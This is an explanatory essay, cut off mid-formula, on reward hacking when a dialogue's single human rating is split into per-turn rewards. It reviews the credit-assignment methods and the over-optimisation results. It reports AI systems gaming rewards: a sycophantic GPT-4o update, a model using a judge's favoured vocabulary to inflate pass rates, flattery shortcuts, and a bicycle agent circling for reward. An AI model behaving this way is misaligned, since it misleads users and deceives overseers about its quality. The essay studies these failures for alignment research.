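# Reward hacking when one human rating is split into many local rewards

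## From a conversation's rating to a trained agent

Reward hacking means gaining reward through behaviour that the reward's designers did not want. Dialogue agents, language models that converse with people, are vulnerable to it because developers train them on scores that only approximate good conversation. People often give a conversation a single rating at the end, but training works better with a reward for each turn or even each word. Several methods now divide this rating into many local rewards, and an agent trained on those may learn to collect them without conversing any better.

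Suppose two people talk for half an hour, and then one of them answers a survey question about how positive or negative they felt during the conversation overall. A developer wants to train an agent on that answer, so that people feel better after talking to it. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) did much the same in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, using the CANDOR collection of 1,656 recorded conversations, which average 31.3 minutes. The collection holds over seven million words, so the average conversation has more than 4,000. The survey answer, called the session score, is a single number for the whole conversation.

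### Training on human ratings

The usual way to train on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from a language model that already writes fluent replies. The model acts as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next utterance based on the conversation so far. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, divide the procedure into three steps.

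First, people rate the policy's output. Most often the policy writes two replies to the same prompt and a person picks the better one.

Second, the developer trains a reward model, a separate network that takes in text and returns a number. With pairwise choices the standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers reply y₀ to reply y₁ is

1 / (1 + exp(r(y₁) − r(y₀))),

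where r is the reward model's score. Training adjusts r until the choices that people actually made come out as likely. Where people gave absolute ratings, the developer can fit r by regression and minimise the squared difference between score and rating, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, explain. A session score is a rating of the absolute kind.

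Third, the policy writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimisation, PPO) makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. No person reads these new replies. The objective is to maximise

E[ r(s, a) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

Here s is the conversation so far, a is the utterance that the policy π chooses, and E is the average over many such choices. The first term favors utterances that the reward model scores highly. The second penalizes moving away from the reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this step, and β sets the size of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) over the utterances that π produces, and it is zero when the two policies agree. An utterance whose probability rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5 contributes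 a log ratio of about 3.

The KL penalty is there because the reward model learned from text that the starting policy wrote. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score text unlike its training data, and its errors grow. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, even ordinary RLHF usually combines a single reward model score at the end of the reply with a local penalty, since the KL penalty applies to every token (a word or piece of a word).

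### Which utterance earned the rating?

This works reasonably well when a person rates one reply to one prompt, because the rating clearly refers to that reply. A score for a whole session is much harder to attribute. If the listener felt good at the end, the cause could be the joke in the third minute, the patient question in the twentieth, or the listener's own good news. Working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later result is called the credit assignment problem.

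Suppose the agent speaks T times and the session score is S. The reward is S for turn T and 0 for every earlier turn. *EPO* (2025) uses the same structure for agents that carry out tasks in simulated environments, where all turns share one final outcome. The simplest training rule gives every utterance in the conversation the same weight, proportional to S minus the average score. It therefore makes a clumsy remark more probable if the conversation scored above average, and a kind remark less probable if the conversation scored below.

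These mistakes cancel out over enough conversations, because clumsy remarks tend to turn up in worse ones, but it can take a lot of conversations. If an agent speaks 60 times in a conversation, and each utterance adds an independent and equally variable amount to the score, then any single utterance accounts for one sixtieth of the variation in the score, a correlation of about 0.13. Noise from the listener's mood and the choice of topic weakens that correlation further. Real utterances depend on one another, so the figure is only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

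The same difficulty arises in research on agents that search the web. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) notes that a reward given only at the end tends to over-credit the last step or under-credit important decisions in the middle. It describes sharing one signal across the whole sequence as simple and robust, but slow to pass credit back to early steps. Another survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), says the problem gets harder as the sequence of actions grows more complex. Both surveys deal with reasoning and tool use, where a program can often check the final answer. The difficulty carries over to conversation and is probably worse there, since the final rating is one person's impression.

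A reward for each turn would remove most of this noise if the turn rewards were correct. In mathematics, developers have tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Doing the same for conversation would require people to rate every utterance, and Lee and colleagues point out that such ratings are hard to collect at scale for long dialogues. Computing the turn rewards from the session score is attractive because it doesn't require these ratings.

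### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

The literature often runs these two terms together. Reward hacking is a kind of behaviour: the policy gains reward by doing something the designers did not want. Over-optimisation is a pattern over the course of training, in which further training raises the learned reward while true quality falls. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes the pattern as a condition on two successive points in training,

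Ĵ(next) > Ĵ(now) and J(next) < J(now),

where Ĵ is the policy's average learned reward and J its average true quality.

Reward hacking can occur without a fall in quality. Wahi reports a case in which an edited prompt led a model to adopt the vocabulary that an automated judge favoured. The judge's pass rate for the model's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual task, did not change. Even when quality does fall, measuring the fall does not show which behaviour caused it.

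*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a stricter definition from earlier work by Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy reward, meaning a stand-in for the true reward, is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy but the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy did. A run in which the true reward rises, peaks and then falls only part of the way back would count as over-optimisation but would not meet this definition.

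A well-known case from conversation is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI shipped on 25 April 2025. It made the model validate nearly anything users told it, including one user's claim to be a god and a prophet. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert observes that the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics. The flattery was obvious once people used the model. It is harder to know from outside whether quality had first risen and then fallen during training.

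### The gold-model experiments

Tracking over-optimisation requires measuring true quality at many points in training, and collecting that many human ratings is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by replacing the human judge with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. The experimenters then trained a policy against a proxy and measured the policy's gold score during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) justifies the substitution by arguing that a small model imitating a large one resembles a large reward model imitating the far larger "reward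 model" of a human being.

The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, and R is the gain in gold score over the start. The constants a and b depend on the proxy: a governs the climb and b how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. A little calculus puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The gain is back to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is about 2.7 times as far out, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Past that point the gold model scores the trained policy below the one it started from. Larger proxies had a smaller b and nearly the same a, so their peaks came later and higher. The formula breaks down close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. For best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes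 n replies and the proxy picks one, the fitted curve was d(a − bd), with other constants.

Gao and colleagues also considered what kind of error could make the gold score fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for a high proxy score raises the gold score by less than the proxy score, but never lowers it. They attribute most of the fall to replies outside the range of the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better within that data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

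The KL penalty did not prevent reward hacking. In the researchers' experiments, a larger penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL, much like ending training sooner. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

Four years on, the rise and fall has held up in other settings, with some qualifications about its shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train the policy directly on preferences, with no separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold measure. Wolf and colleagues tested whether fresh labels help by repeating the whole pipeline four times, each time labelling replies from the latest policy. In the first round the gold score dropped below zero at high KL, but by the fourth it stayed positive. Some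 over-optimisation remained whatever they tried, and for most methods the gains had faded after three rounds. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues had predicted that the benefit would grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and the fading gains are at least consistent with that shape.

The newest revision concerns the amount of data, for which the 2022 experiments gave no clean law. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. This agrees with the early part of the older curve, where the gain grows with √K, but adds a ceiling that depends on the data. The ceiling rises slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested with a 70-billion-parameter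 gold model, raises √log M by only about 40%. Their fit is very good (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy under best-of-n), although plain log M does almost as well at 0.990. They chose among or reweighted replies from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

Whether a rise and fall has to happen is less settled. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a result that this pattern is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among sampled outputs. Wahi, discussing the same kind of method, lists other possible outcomes, including steady improvement and immediate decline, and explains why an imperfect reward need not do harm. A reward model that scores every reply exactly one point too high still ranks all replies correctly. The harm depends on whether the errors favour replies that training can reach.

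Gao et al., Wolf et al. and Aouad et al. all scored single replies to a prompt rather than half-hour conversations, and used a model to supply the gold score.

### What splitting might add

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot capture any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. A session score has this problem from the start, because someone may feel cheerful after half an hour of flattery, or flat after a conversation that did them good.

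Let V be the true quality of a conversation and S its session score. Let Ŝ be the prediction of a reward model that scores whole conversations without splitting anything, and let Σr be the sum of the turn rewards. If all four are on the same scale, then

Σr − V = (S − V) + (Ŝ − S) + (Σr − Ŝ).

The difference S − V comes from the human rating, and any method that learns from the rating inherits it. The difference Ŝ − S comes from using a learned reward model, and the gold-model experiments measure this kind of error. Splitting the rating adds the difference Σr − Ŝ. The question is whether this last difference stays small in the conversations a trained policy produces, or whether it creates shortcuts that the undivided score would not have allowed. Even if the totals stay close, splitting may still create shortcuts, because an agent that optimises each utterance for its own turn reward does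 not optimise the total.

An agent that flatters people because flattery earns high ratings is using a shortcut that existed before the rating was split, and splitting only passes it on. Splitting could also create a new shortcut, in which the agent fills a half-hour conversation with small pleasantries because each earns a small turn reward, even though they would not raise the listener's overall rating.

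## Splitting one session score into turn rewards

A session score holds very little information about individual turns. The video conversations in CANDOR average 159 turns, and each participant gives only one rating. Lee and colleagues trained their reward models on 500 of these conversations, so a model had to learn the value of roughly 30,000 utterances from 500 ratings.

The ratings also bunch together. On a scale that runs to 100, about 77% are 70 or higher and only 2% are below 50. Only around 11 of 500 conversations went badly, which gives a model few examples to learn from. The bunching also makes the ratings easy to guess. Predicting the average rating every time gives a mean squared error of 245, a typical miss of just under 16 points. A method that splits the score should at least have a lower error than this.

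### Equal shares and changing forecasts

The simplest split gives every turn the same credit. Iterative relative credit refinement (IRCR), which Gangwani and colleagues introduced in 2020, works this way. As Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, describe it, IRCR rewards an action a in a situation s with the average final score of all the episodes that contain the pair:

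r(s, a) = E[ S | (s, a) occurs in the episode ].

Dividing by the number of turns T makes the rewards add up to the score. In a small game, the same situation comes up thousands of times, so averaging the scores can separate good moves from bad ones. In a conversation, the state s includes everything said so far, so the same pair of state and utterance almost never recurs. Each utterance's reward is therefore the score of the one conversation it came from, divided by T. A network trained on these labels can still average over similar utterances, but the labels themselves don't solve the credit assignment problem.

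RUDDER takes a different route, through forecasts. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a network to predict the final score again after every step. Write g_t for the prediction after turn t. The turn reward is the change in the forecast,

r_t = g_t − g_{t−1}.

If the network predicts a final rating of 74 before the agent asks about the listener's sister and 77 afterward, the question earns 3 points. Adding up the rewards cancels the intermediate predictions, leaving the last prediction minus the first. An extra reward at the end makes up any difference between this sum and the actual score, so the total equals that score however poor the predictions were.

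Poor forecasts still put credit in the wrong place. If the forecast drifts from 74 to 75 and back during two turns of small talk that changed nothing, the two turns get spurious rewards of +1 and −1. Arjona-Medina and colleagues list such rewards among the method's limitations. They reduce them with an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. Its consecutive forecasts share most of their errors, so those errors largely cancel when one forecast is subtracted from the next.

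RUDDER also describes a problem called "explaining away". Late states often carry traces of what happened earlier, and a network can predict the score from those traces without learning which earlier action mattered. Such traces are common in conversation. If the listener says near the end that it was lovely to talk, the network can raise its prediction only at that sentence, and the credit goes to whatever the agent said just before it. RUDDER's remedy is to feed the network only the change between consecutive steps, so that a late input cannot store earlier contributions. In Atari games this meant subtracting one video frame from the next. An utterance is already a change to the transcript, but it can refer back to any earlier part of the conversation, so the remedy probably works less well there.

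The evidence for RUDDER comes from small artificial tasks and 52 Atari games. RUDDER learned faster than a standard PPO agent in 32 of the games and more slowly in the other 20. When Lee and colleagues used it as a baseline on CANDOR, its turn rewards predicted the session score less accurately than guessing the average would have, with a mean squared error of 286. IRCR did worse still, with an error of 394.

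### Fitting turn rewards to the total

It is also possible to skip the forecasts and look directly for turn rewards with the right sum. A network assigns a reward r(s_t, a_t) to each turn, and training minimises

L_LS = E[ ( S − Σ r(s_t, a_t) )² ],

where the sum runs over the T turns of a conversation and the average over conversations. This is least-squares return decomposition. It assumes that the score really is, at least roughly, a sum of separate contributions. Ren and colleagues give examples where that is reasonable, such as the distance a robot runs or the number of products a factory makes. A feeling at the end of half an hour is a less obvious case, since one insult can cancel a great deal of pleasantness.

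Even when the assumption holds, the data may not determine the turn rewards. Suppose a turn's reward depends only on its type. Least squares is then an ordinary regression of session scores on the number of turns of each type, such as jokes, questions and compliments. If every session has as many questions as jokes, the regression can estimate the combined value of a joke and a question but not their separate values. Two points per joke and none per question fits as well as the reverse. Real reward models are far more flexible than this, and Ren and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because there are so many fewer scores than steps. They warn that some solutions minimise the loss but do little to guide the policy.

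Least squares is also expensive. To compute the error for a single rating, the network has to score every turn of the conversation, each with its long history. Ren and colleagues' randomised return decomposition (RRD) avoids this by scoring a random sample I of K turns and scaling up:

X = (T/K) · Σ_{t in I} r_t.

Training then minimises the average of (S − X)². *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes RRD as a bridge between direct decomposition and IRCR that trades accuracy against complexity. This trade-off also affects the turn rewards, as a short derivation shows.

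Every turn has the same chance K/T of entering the sample, so the average of X over samples is the full sum Σr. Write the error as

S − X = (S − Σr) + (Σr − X).

Squaring gives the two squares and a cross term, 2(S − Σr)(Σr − X). Over all possible samples the cross term averages to zero, because Σr − X does. What remains is

E[(S − X)²] = (S − Σr)² + Var(X).

The first term is the least-squares loss for that conversation. For the second, the standard formula for sampling without replacement gives

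Var(X) = (T²/K) · (T − K)/(T − 1) · σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the turn rewards within the conversation. RRD therefore fits the total and at the same time penalises turn rewards for differing from one another. With K = T the penalty vanishes and RRD becomes plain least squares. With K = 1 each turn has to predict the whole score by itself, and for conversations of equal length the best solution is IRCR's equal shares.

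For a conversation of T = 160 turns and a sample of K = 32, the factor in front of σ² is 644 (or 640 if the variance divides by T − 1 instead of T). For example, suppose one remark raised the listener's rating by 10 points and the other 159 turns contributed equally. A reward model that credits the remark correctly matches the total exactly. But four times in five the sample misses the remark, and the estimate falls 10 points short. One time in five the sample includes it, multiplies it by five, and overshoots by 40. The average squared error is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1,600 = 400, well above the 245 for guessing the mean. If training can adjust only that remark's reward, it sets the reward to 2 points instead of 10. If it can adjust the other turns as well, it reduces the error further by spreading the 10 points evenly over the whole conversation.

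The penalty has benefits too. Ren and colleagues tested RRD on simulated robots that learn to walk and run for up to 1,000 steps, with K = 64. The agent received only the sum of the simulator's step rewards, at the end. RRD generally beat both IRCR and RUDDER, and in most of the tasks it also beat a version with the penalty subtracted. Smooth rewards seem to help when many splits fit the data. In these tasks, though, the final score was a sum of step rewards by construction, and a running robot earns much the same reward at each step. If a conversation's rating depends mainly on two or three remarks, a method that pushes rewards toward equal shares will tend to miss them.

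Lee and colleagues saw something like this on CANDOR. RRD was the only one of the three methods to beat predicting the mean, with an error of 172, but they describe its predictions as very conservative and often close to the average. Its turn rewards had a variance of 0.023, or a standard deviation of 0.15 points, compared with an average of roughly half a point per turn when a rating of about 78 is spread over 160 turns.

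### Adding the listener's face

To get more contrast between turns, Lee and colleagues brought in a listener signal, meaning a reaction of the listener that serves as evidence about one particular turn. Their method, GELI, uses the listener's facial expression after each utterance. A classifier trained on labelled photographs of faces decides whether the expression is positive, and in their data only happiness counts. The target is 1 for a positive expression and 0 for anything else. Training minimises a mixture,

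L_GELI = λ · L_RRD + (1 − λ) · E[ ( f_t − r(s_t, a_t) )² ],

where f_t is the 0-or-1 label for turn t and λ sets the balance. The first part pulls the total towards the session score, and the second pulls each turn reward towards the listener's reaction.

The reward model, a 406-million-parameter version of the language model BART, takes only text as input. During training it has to learn which words tend to precede a happy face, and afterwards it can score a new utterance without a camera. This is necessary because the policy will generate replies that no listener has reacted to.

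To measure whether credit goes to turns that listeners responded to, Lee and colleagues took the average turn reward where the listener's face was positive and subtracted the average where it was not. This affect gap was 0.007 for RRD alone, which is small compared with the 0.15 standard deviation of its turn rewards. For GELI the gap was 0.063, while the error on the total rose only slightly, from 172 to 177. The variance of the turn rewards more than tripled, to 0.078.

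A model trained on the face labels alone had a gap of 0.256, but the squared error between the sum of its turn rewards and the session score was 1,546. Part of that error comes from scale, because the model was not trained to make its rewards add up to a number in the survey's range. We cannot tell from the error whether conversations with more happy faces got higher ratings.

Lee and colleagues also asked people to read the text of a conversation and judge whether the speaker's next utterance would make the listener feel positive. The judgements were 0.087 higher on average where the listener's face had in fact been positive. This supports using the face as a signal, though the link is weak. The human figure is not on quite the same scale as the models' figures, because people gave yes-or-no answers while GELI's rewards are partly in points of the session score. GELI's figure is about three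 quarters of the human one, but this ratio does not measure how close GELI comes to human sensitivity.

### Asking a language model to divide the score

GELI's designers chose by hand to score a happy face as 1 and every other face as 0. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) replaces this rule with a large language model. The method, LLM-GELI, gives OpenAI's o3-mini the whole transcript and the session score. It prompts the model to pick out the utterances of one speaker that mattered, give each a positive, negative or zero share, and make the shares add up to the score. A small text-only reward model then learns to predict these shares from the conversation up to each utterance.

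A multimodal version adds short written descriptions of the listener's behaviour to the transcript. Software generates them from measurements of pitch, loudness, gaze, nodding, smiling and the probabilities of eight facial emotions, averaged over each utterance. In one CANDOR conversation, a speaker asks whether the listener has finished college. The text-only version gives the question a neutral or slightly positive reward, while the multimodal version gives it a clearly negative one. The paper plausibly suggests that the listener's face or voice showed discomfort, but no one asked the listener to confirm this.

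Two related methods come from research on agents that negotiate, persuade and cooperate in role-play. They use SOTOPIA, a simulated environment in which two language models play characters with private goals and a third model scores the outcome. The score at the end is therefore a model's judgement, with no human rating behind it. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, turn it into turn rewards by multiplication:

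r_t = G · A_t.

Each utterance's reward is the episode score G multiplied by A_t, an attribution between 0 and 1 that GPT-4o assigns to the utterance after reading the whole dialogue. If a negotiation scores 9 out of 10 and an offer has an attribution of 0.8, the offer earns 7.2. With the same attribution in an episode that scored 3, it would earn 2.4.

The attributions don't have to add up to 1, so the turn rewards in Sotopia-RL don't necessarily add up to the episode score G. Ten utterances with an attribution of 0.8 each would receive a total of 72 points from an episode that scored 9. The full method repeats the calculation for several qualities, such as progress towards the goal and care for the relationship. It rescales each quality so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1, then takes a weighted average. The formula doesn't specify whether the lowest and highest values come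 from a single episode or the whole dataset. If they come from a single episode, G cancels out, and the best remark in a failed negotiation gets the same reward as the best remark in a successful one. If they come from the whole dataset, G still affects the rewards.

Yu and colleagues defend the attributions by pointing out that different families of language models produce largely similar ones, with rank correlations above 0.7. The similarity rules out pure noise, but it would also arise if the models were wrong in the same way about what makes a negotiation succeed.

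*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) objects that such attributions have no theoretical basis and judge an utterance only by what it did for the outcome that happened to follow. A remark may open up good possibilities that the partner then fails to take. SAVOIR therefore values utterances by simulation. For a subset C of the agent's utterances, it rebuilds the dialogue with only those utterances and the partner's replies to them. It then has two models continue the dialogue, usually twice, and averages the scores to get v(C). The reward for an utterance is its Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory. This is the average amount by which adding the utterance raises v, over all the orders in which the utterances could be added.

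Suppose an agent asks what the other side needs and then makes an offer that fits the answer. The simulated score is 5 with neither utterance, 6 with only the question, 5 with only the offer and 9 with both. The question adds 1 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. The offer adds 0 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its value is 1.5. Shapley values always sum to the total change in score, which here is 9 minus 5, or 4. This method gives the question credit for making the offer work.

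A set of n utterances has 2ⁿ subsets, so Feng and colleagues sample at most 200 of them and estimate the values by weighted regression. Even so, one dialogue can require 400 simulated continuations. The values are guaranteed to add up only to a simulated gain in score, which can differ from the score the dialogue received, and SAVOIR then rescales them to run from 0 to 10, so they no longer add up to that gain. The fairness of the division depends on how well the simulated partner and the judging model stand in for people. Removing utterances from the middle of a conversation also produces unnatural dialogues, which the models must continue.

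### A good total and the wrong turns

Both papers on CANDOR report the affect gap and the error on the total. The LLM-GELI figures come from the 2025 paper, and the others come from Lee and colleagues.

| Source of the turn rewards | Squared error on the session score | Affect gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, same for everyone | 245 | 0 |
| IRCR | 394 | 0.008 |
| RUDDER | 286 | 0.003 |
| RRD, K = 32 | 172 | 0.007 |
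| RRD, K = 160 | 188 | 0.008 |
| Listener's face alone | 1,546 | 0.256 |
| GELI | 177 | 0.063 |
| LLM-GELI, text only | 25 | −0.001 |
| LLM-GELI, multimodal | 24 | 0.012 |
| Human raters | not measured | 0.087 |

LLM-GELI's error of 25 means a typical miss of 5 points, against 13 for RRD. How impressive this is depends on which model produced the summed rewards. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* defines the error on the small reward model, which never sees the session score, and sets aside 40 of 400 conversations for testing. However, its results table labels the two rows with the large language model, whose prompt contains the score and an instruction to match it.

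The paper does not say whether the sums came from the language model's own shares or from the small model's predictions on unseen conversations. If they came from the language model, an error of 25 only shows that o3-mini can make a long list of numbers add up to a given total, give or take 5 points. If they came from the small model, the words alone account for about 90% of the variation in how participants said they felt. That would be remarkable after training on 360 conversations, since RRD trains on the totals directly and accounts for about 30%. The small model learns one turn at a time, and nothing in its loss corrects errors that build up over a long conversation. The first explanation seems far more likely, and until this is settled, the figure should not count as evidence that LLM-GELI predicts ratings well.

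The other differences in error on the total are also uncertain. Lee and colleagues tested on 50 conversations and trained each reward model once. If the errors are roughly normal, a mean squared error of 172 from 50 conversations has a standard error of about 35, so the order of 172, 177 and 188 could easily change with another test set. The 2025 paper repeats these baseline figures exactly, although it split the conversations into training and test sets differently.

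Even a precise figure for the error on the total would combine the error of predicting a rating at all, Ŝ − S, with the error that splitting adds, Σr − Ŝ. Separating the two would require a comparison with an undivided predictor trained on the same conversations, which neither paper reports. Much of RRD's error may reflect how hard it is to tell from a transcript how someone felt.

The more basic problem is that the total doesn't determine how credit is divided among the turns. Adding 5 points to one turn's reward and subtracting 5 from another's leaves the sum and the error on the total unchanged, but a policy trained on the new rewards learns to make a different remark. RRD and GELI are close to a real example. Their errors on the total are practically equal, yet GELI's affect gap is nine times as large as RRD's, and people who compared the trained agents' replies clearly preferred GELI's.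 The text-only LLM-GELI has almost the lowest error in the table but no affect gap.

The affect gap is only a partial check because it measures agreement with one visible reaction, and a remark can help a conversation without making anyone smile. GELI also trains on the same face labels used to measure the gap, which partly explains its larger gap. Showing that a split credits the right turns would require evidence about individual turns that the method was not trained on, and none of these figures provides that.

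## What an exact split guarantees, and what turn-by-turn training undoes

Suppose a split were exact, meaning that the turn rewards of every conversation, recorded or new, added up to its session score. Two reinforcement learning theorems then guarantee that the policy with the highest total turn reward also has the highest session score. Both theorems assume whole-conversation training, which values an utterance by the rewards of its own turn and every later turn. GELI and Sotopia-RL use turn-by-turn training, which rewards an utterance only for its own turn, and an exact split guarantees almost nothing under that kind of training.

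### Two theorems about the best policy

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two reward schemes return-equivalent if every policy earns the same expected total under both. An exact split meets a stricter condition, because it preserves the total for every conversation. The theorem that return-equivalent schemes have the same best policy follows almost directly from the definition, since training looks for the policy with the highest expected total. The rest of the ranking stays the same too. The KL penalty does not change this, because it depends on the policy and not on how the reward is divided.

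The older theorem concerns reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first the agent earned a reward whenever it moved closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved away. It learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

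Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with a few positions in a row. Every step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and a step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back together gain 3 − 2 = 1 point, so an agent with unlimited time can repeat the loop forever. If a step back also deducts 3 extra points, the bonus and the penalty cancel, and the loop loses 2 points, as it would without the bonus.

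Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′ the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Over an episode, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential is zero at the end, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent's actions cannot change this sum, so the best policy stays the best whatever potential the designer picks.

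Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus of any other form, except one that only rescales the reward, can change the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore has no other safe choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

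The potential has to be the same at every end state, which matters in conversation because conversations end in many different ways. If a designer used the listener's current mood as the potential and let it keep its value at the end, the agent would earn a bonus for ending while the listener was in a good mood, on top of whatever the session score already gave for that.

For conversations, the two theorems are equivalent. The state contains everything said so far, so the running total of the turn rewards is a function of the state. If we use this total as the potential, set it to zero once the conversation is over, and set γ to 1, then each turn reward before the last is the change in potential, and the last is the session score minus the running total before that turn. Every exact split is therefore the undivided session score plus a potential-based bonus.

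### Why an exact split is never unique

Since any potential will do, any running total will do. To see what this means for single turns, take an exact split with turn rewards r_t and change it to

r′_t = r_t + ψ_t − ψ_{t−1}, with ψ₀ = ψ_T = 0.

Here ψ_t can be any number computed from the conversation up to and including the agent's utterance at turn t. When the rewards are summed over the conversation, each ψ is added once and subtracted once, so the total does not change. Any two exact splits are related in this way, with ψ_t as the difference between their running totals after turn t.

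Under whole-conversation training, the agent judges an utterance at turn t by the sum of the rewards from t onwards. The change subtracts ψ_{t−1} from that sum. Since ψ_{t−1} depends only on what came before turn t, it is the same for every utterance the agent might choose at t, so subtracting it doesn't affect how they compare.

Turn-by-turn training uses only r_t + ψ_t − ψ_{t−1}. The choice of utterance again doesn't affect ψ_{t−1}, but it does affect ψ_t, so the agent picks the utterance with the highest r_t + ψ_t. Because ψ_t is arbitrary, for any utterance there is an exact split that makes it score highest. Only the choice on the final turn is unaffected, since ψ_T is zero. If the agent speaks 60 times in a conversation, an exact total doesn't determine which utterances it will learn for the first 59.

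In a two-turn example, the agent can open with a useful question, which leads to a session score of 8, or with flattery, which leads to a 6. The table shows two ways to divide each score between the turns.

| Opening | Session score | One exact split | Another exact split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful question | 8 | 8, then 0 | 2, then 6 |
| Flattery | 6 | 6, then 0 | 5, then 1 |

Whole-conversation training credits the opening with the rewards from both turns, so the question is worth 8 and flattery 6 whichever split the developer uses. Turn-by-turn training compares only the opening's own rewards. The agent learns to ask if the split gives the question 8 and flattery 6, but learns to flatter if it gives them 2 and 5. Changing from the first split to the second corresponds to ψ₁ = −6 for the question and −1 for flattery.

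The split that favours flattery is plausible. A question may give little pleasure until the agent's next remark uses the answer, while a compliment pleases straight away. Someone who assigned credit according to when the listener seemed pleased would arrive at rewards much like 2 and 6 for the question and 5 and 1 for the flattery.

More session scores would not distinguish the two splits, because both fit every score perfectly. Something other than the total has to determine ψ. In RRD it is the pressure towards equal turn rewards, and in GELI it is mostly the listener's face. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* mentions the hope that a second source of data will remove some of the ambiguity left by the first. A listener signal does narrow the choice, but towards rewards that match the immediate reaction, which favours flattery in the example.

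### Turn-by-turn training in GELI and Sotopia-RL

Lee and colleagues train GELI's policy to maximise r(s_t, a_t) minus a KL penalty, with no term for later turns. For this stage, they set aside about 100,000 pairs of history and utterance from the CANDOR recordings. Given a conversation history, the policy writes the next utterance, the reward model scores it, and the conversation stops there. Because training never includes replies to the policy's own utterances, a question that improves the conversation two turns later gets only the credit the reward model assigns when the question is asked.

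Yu and colleagues also split each practice dialogue into separate pairs of history and utterance, and train on each utterance's own reward. They describe this as a simplification for efficiency, and expect the reward model to capture the necessary information about later turns. Their turn rewards need not add up to the episode score, so return equivalence does not apply to Sotopia-RL.

They also compared their rule with one that keeps the total. In this version, which they call "scaled", the language model divides the episode score into shares that sum to one. On the hard set of SOTOPIA scenarios, the agent trained this way reached a goal score of 6.74 out of 10, almost the same as the starting policy's 6.76. The starting policy had only imitated GPT-4o's dialogues. The version without the constraint reached 7.21.

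Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the language model's greater freedom in assigning scores. Another likely reason is that a larger share for one turn leaves less for the others. If an agent asks a good question and then makes three good offers, the offers reduce the question's share, even though the question was no less useful. Preserving the total seems not to have helped turn-by-turn training here, and it may have hurt.

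### The split that turn-by-turn training needs

One exact split makes turn-by-turn training correct. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a split optimal if, after any utterance, the expected sum of all future turn rewards is zero. An utterance then has no delayed effect on reward, so an agent can ignore later turns when choosing it.

They also show what such a split looks like. Let q(s_t, a_t) be the session score to expect once the agent has said a_t, averaged over everything the listener and the agent might say afterwards. The expected future rewards are zero exactly when the expected turn reward is

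q(s_t, a_t) − q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}),

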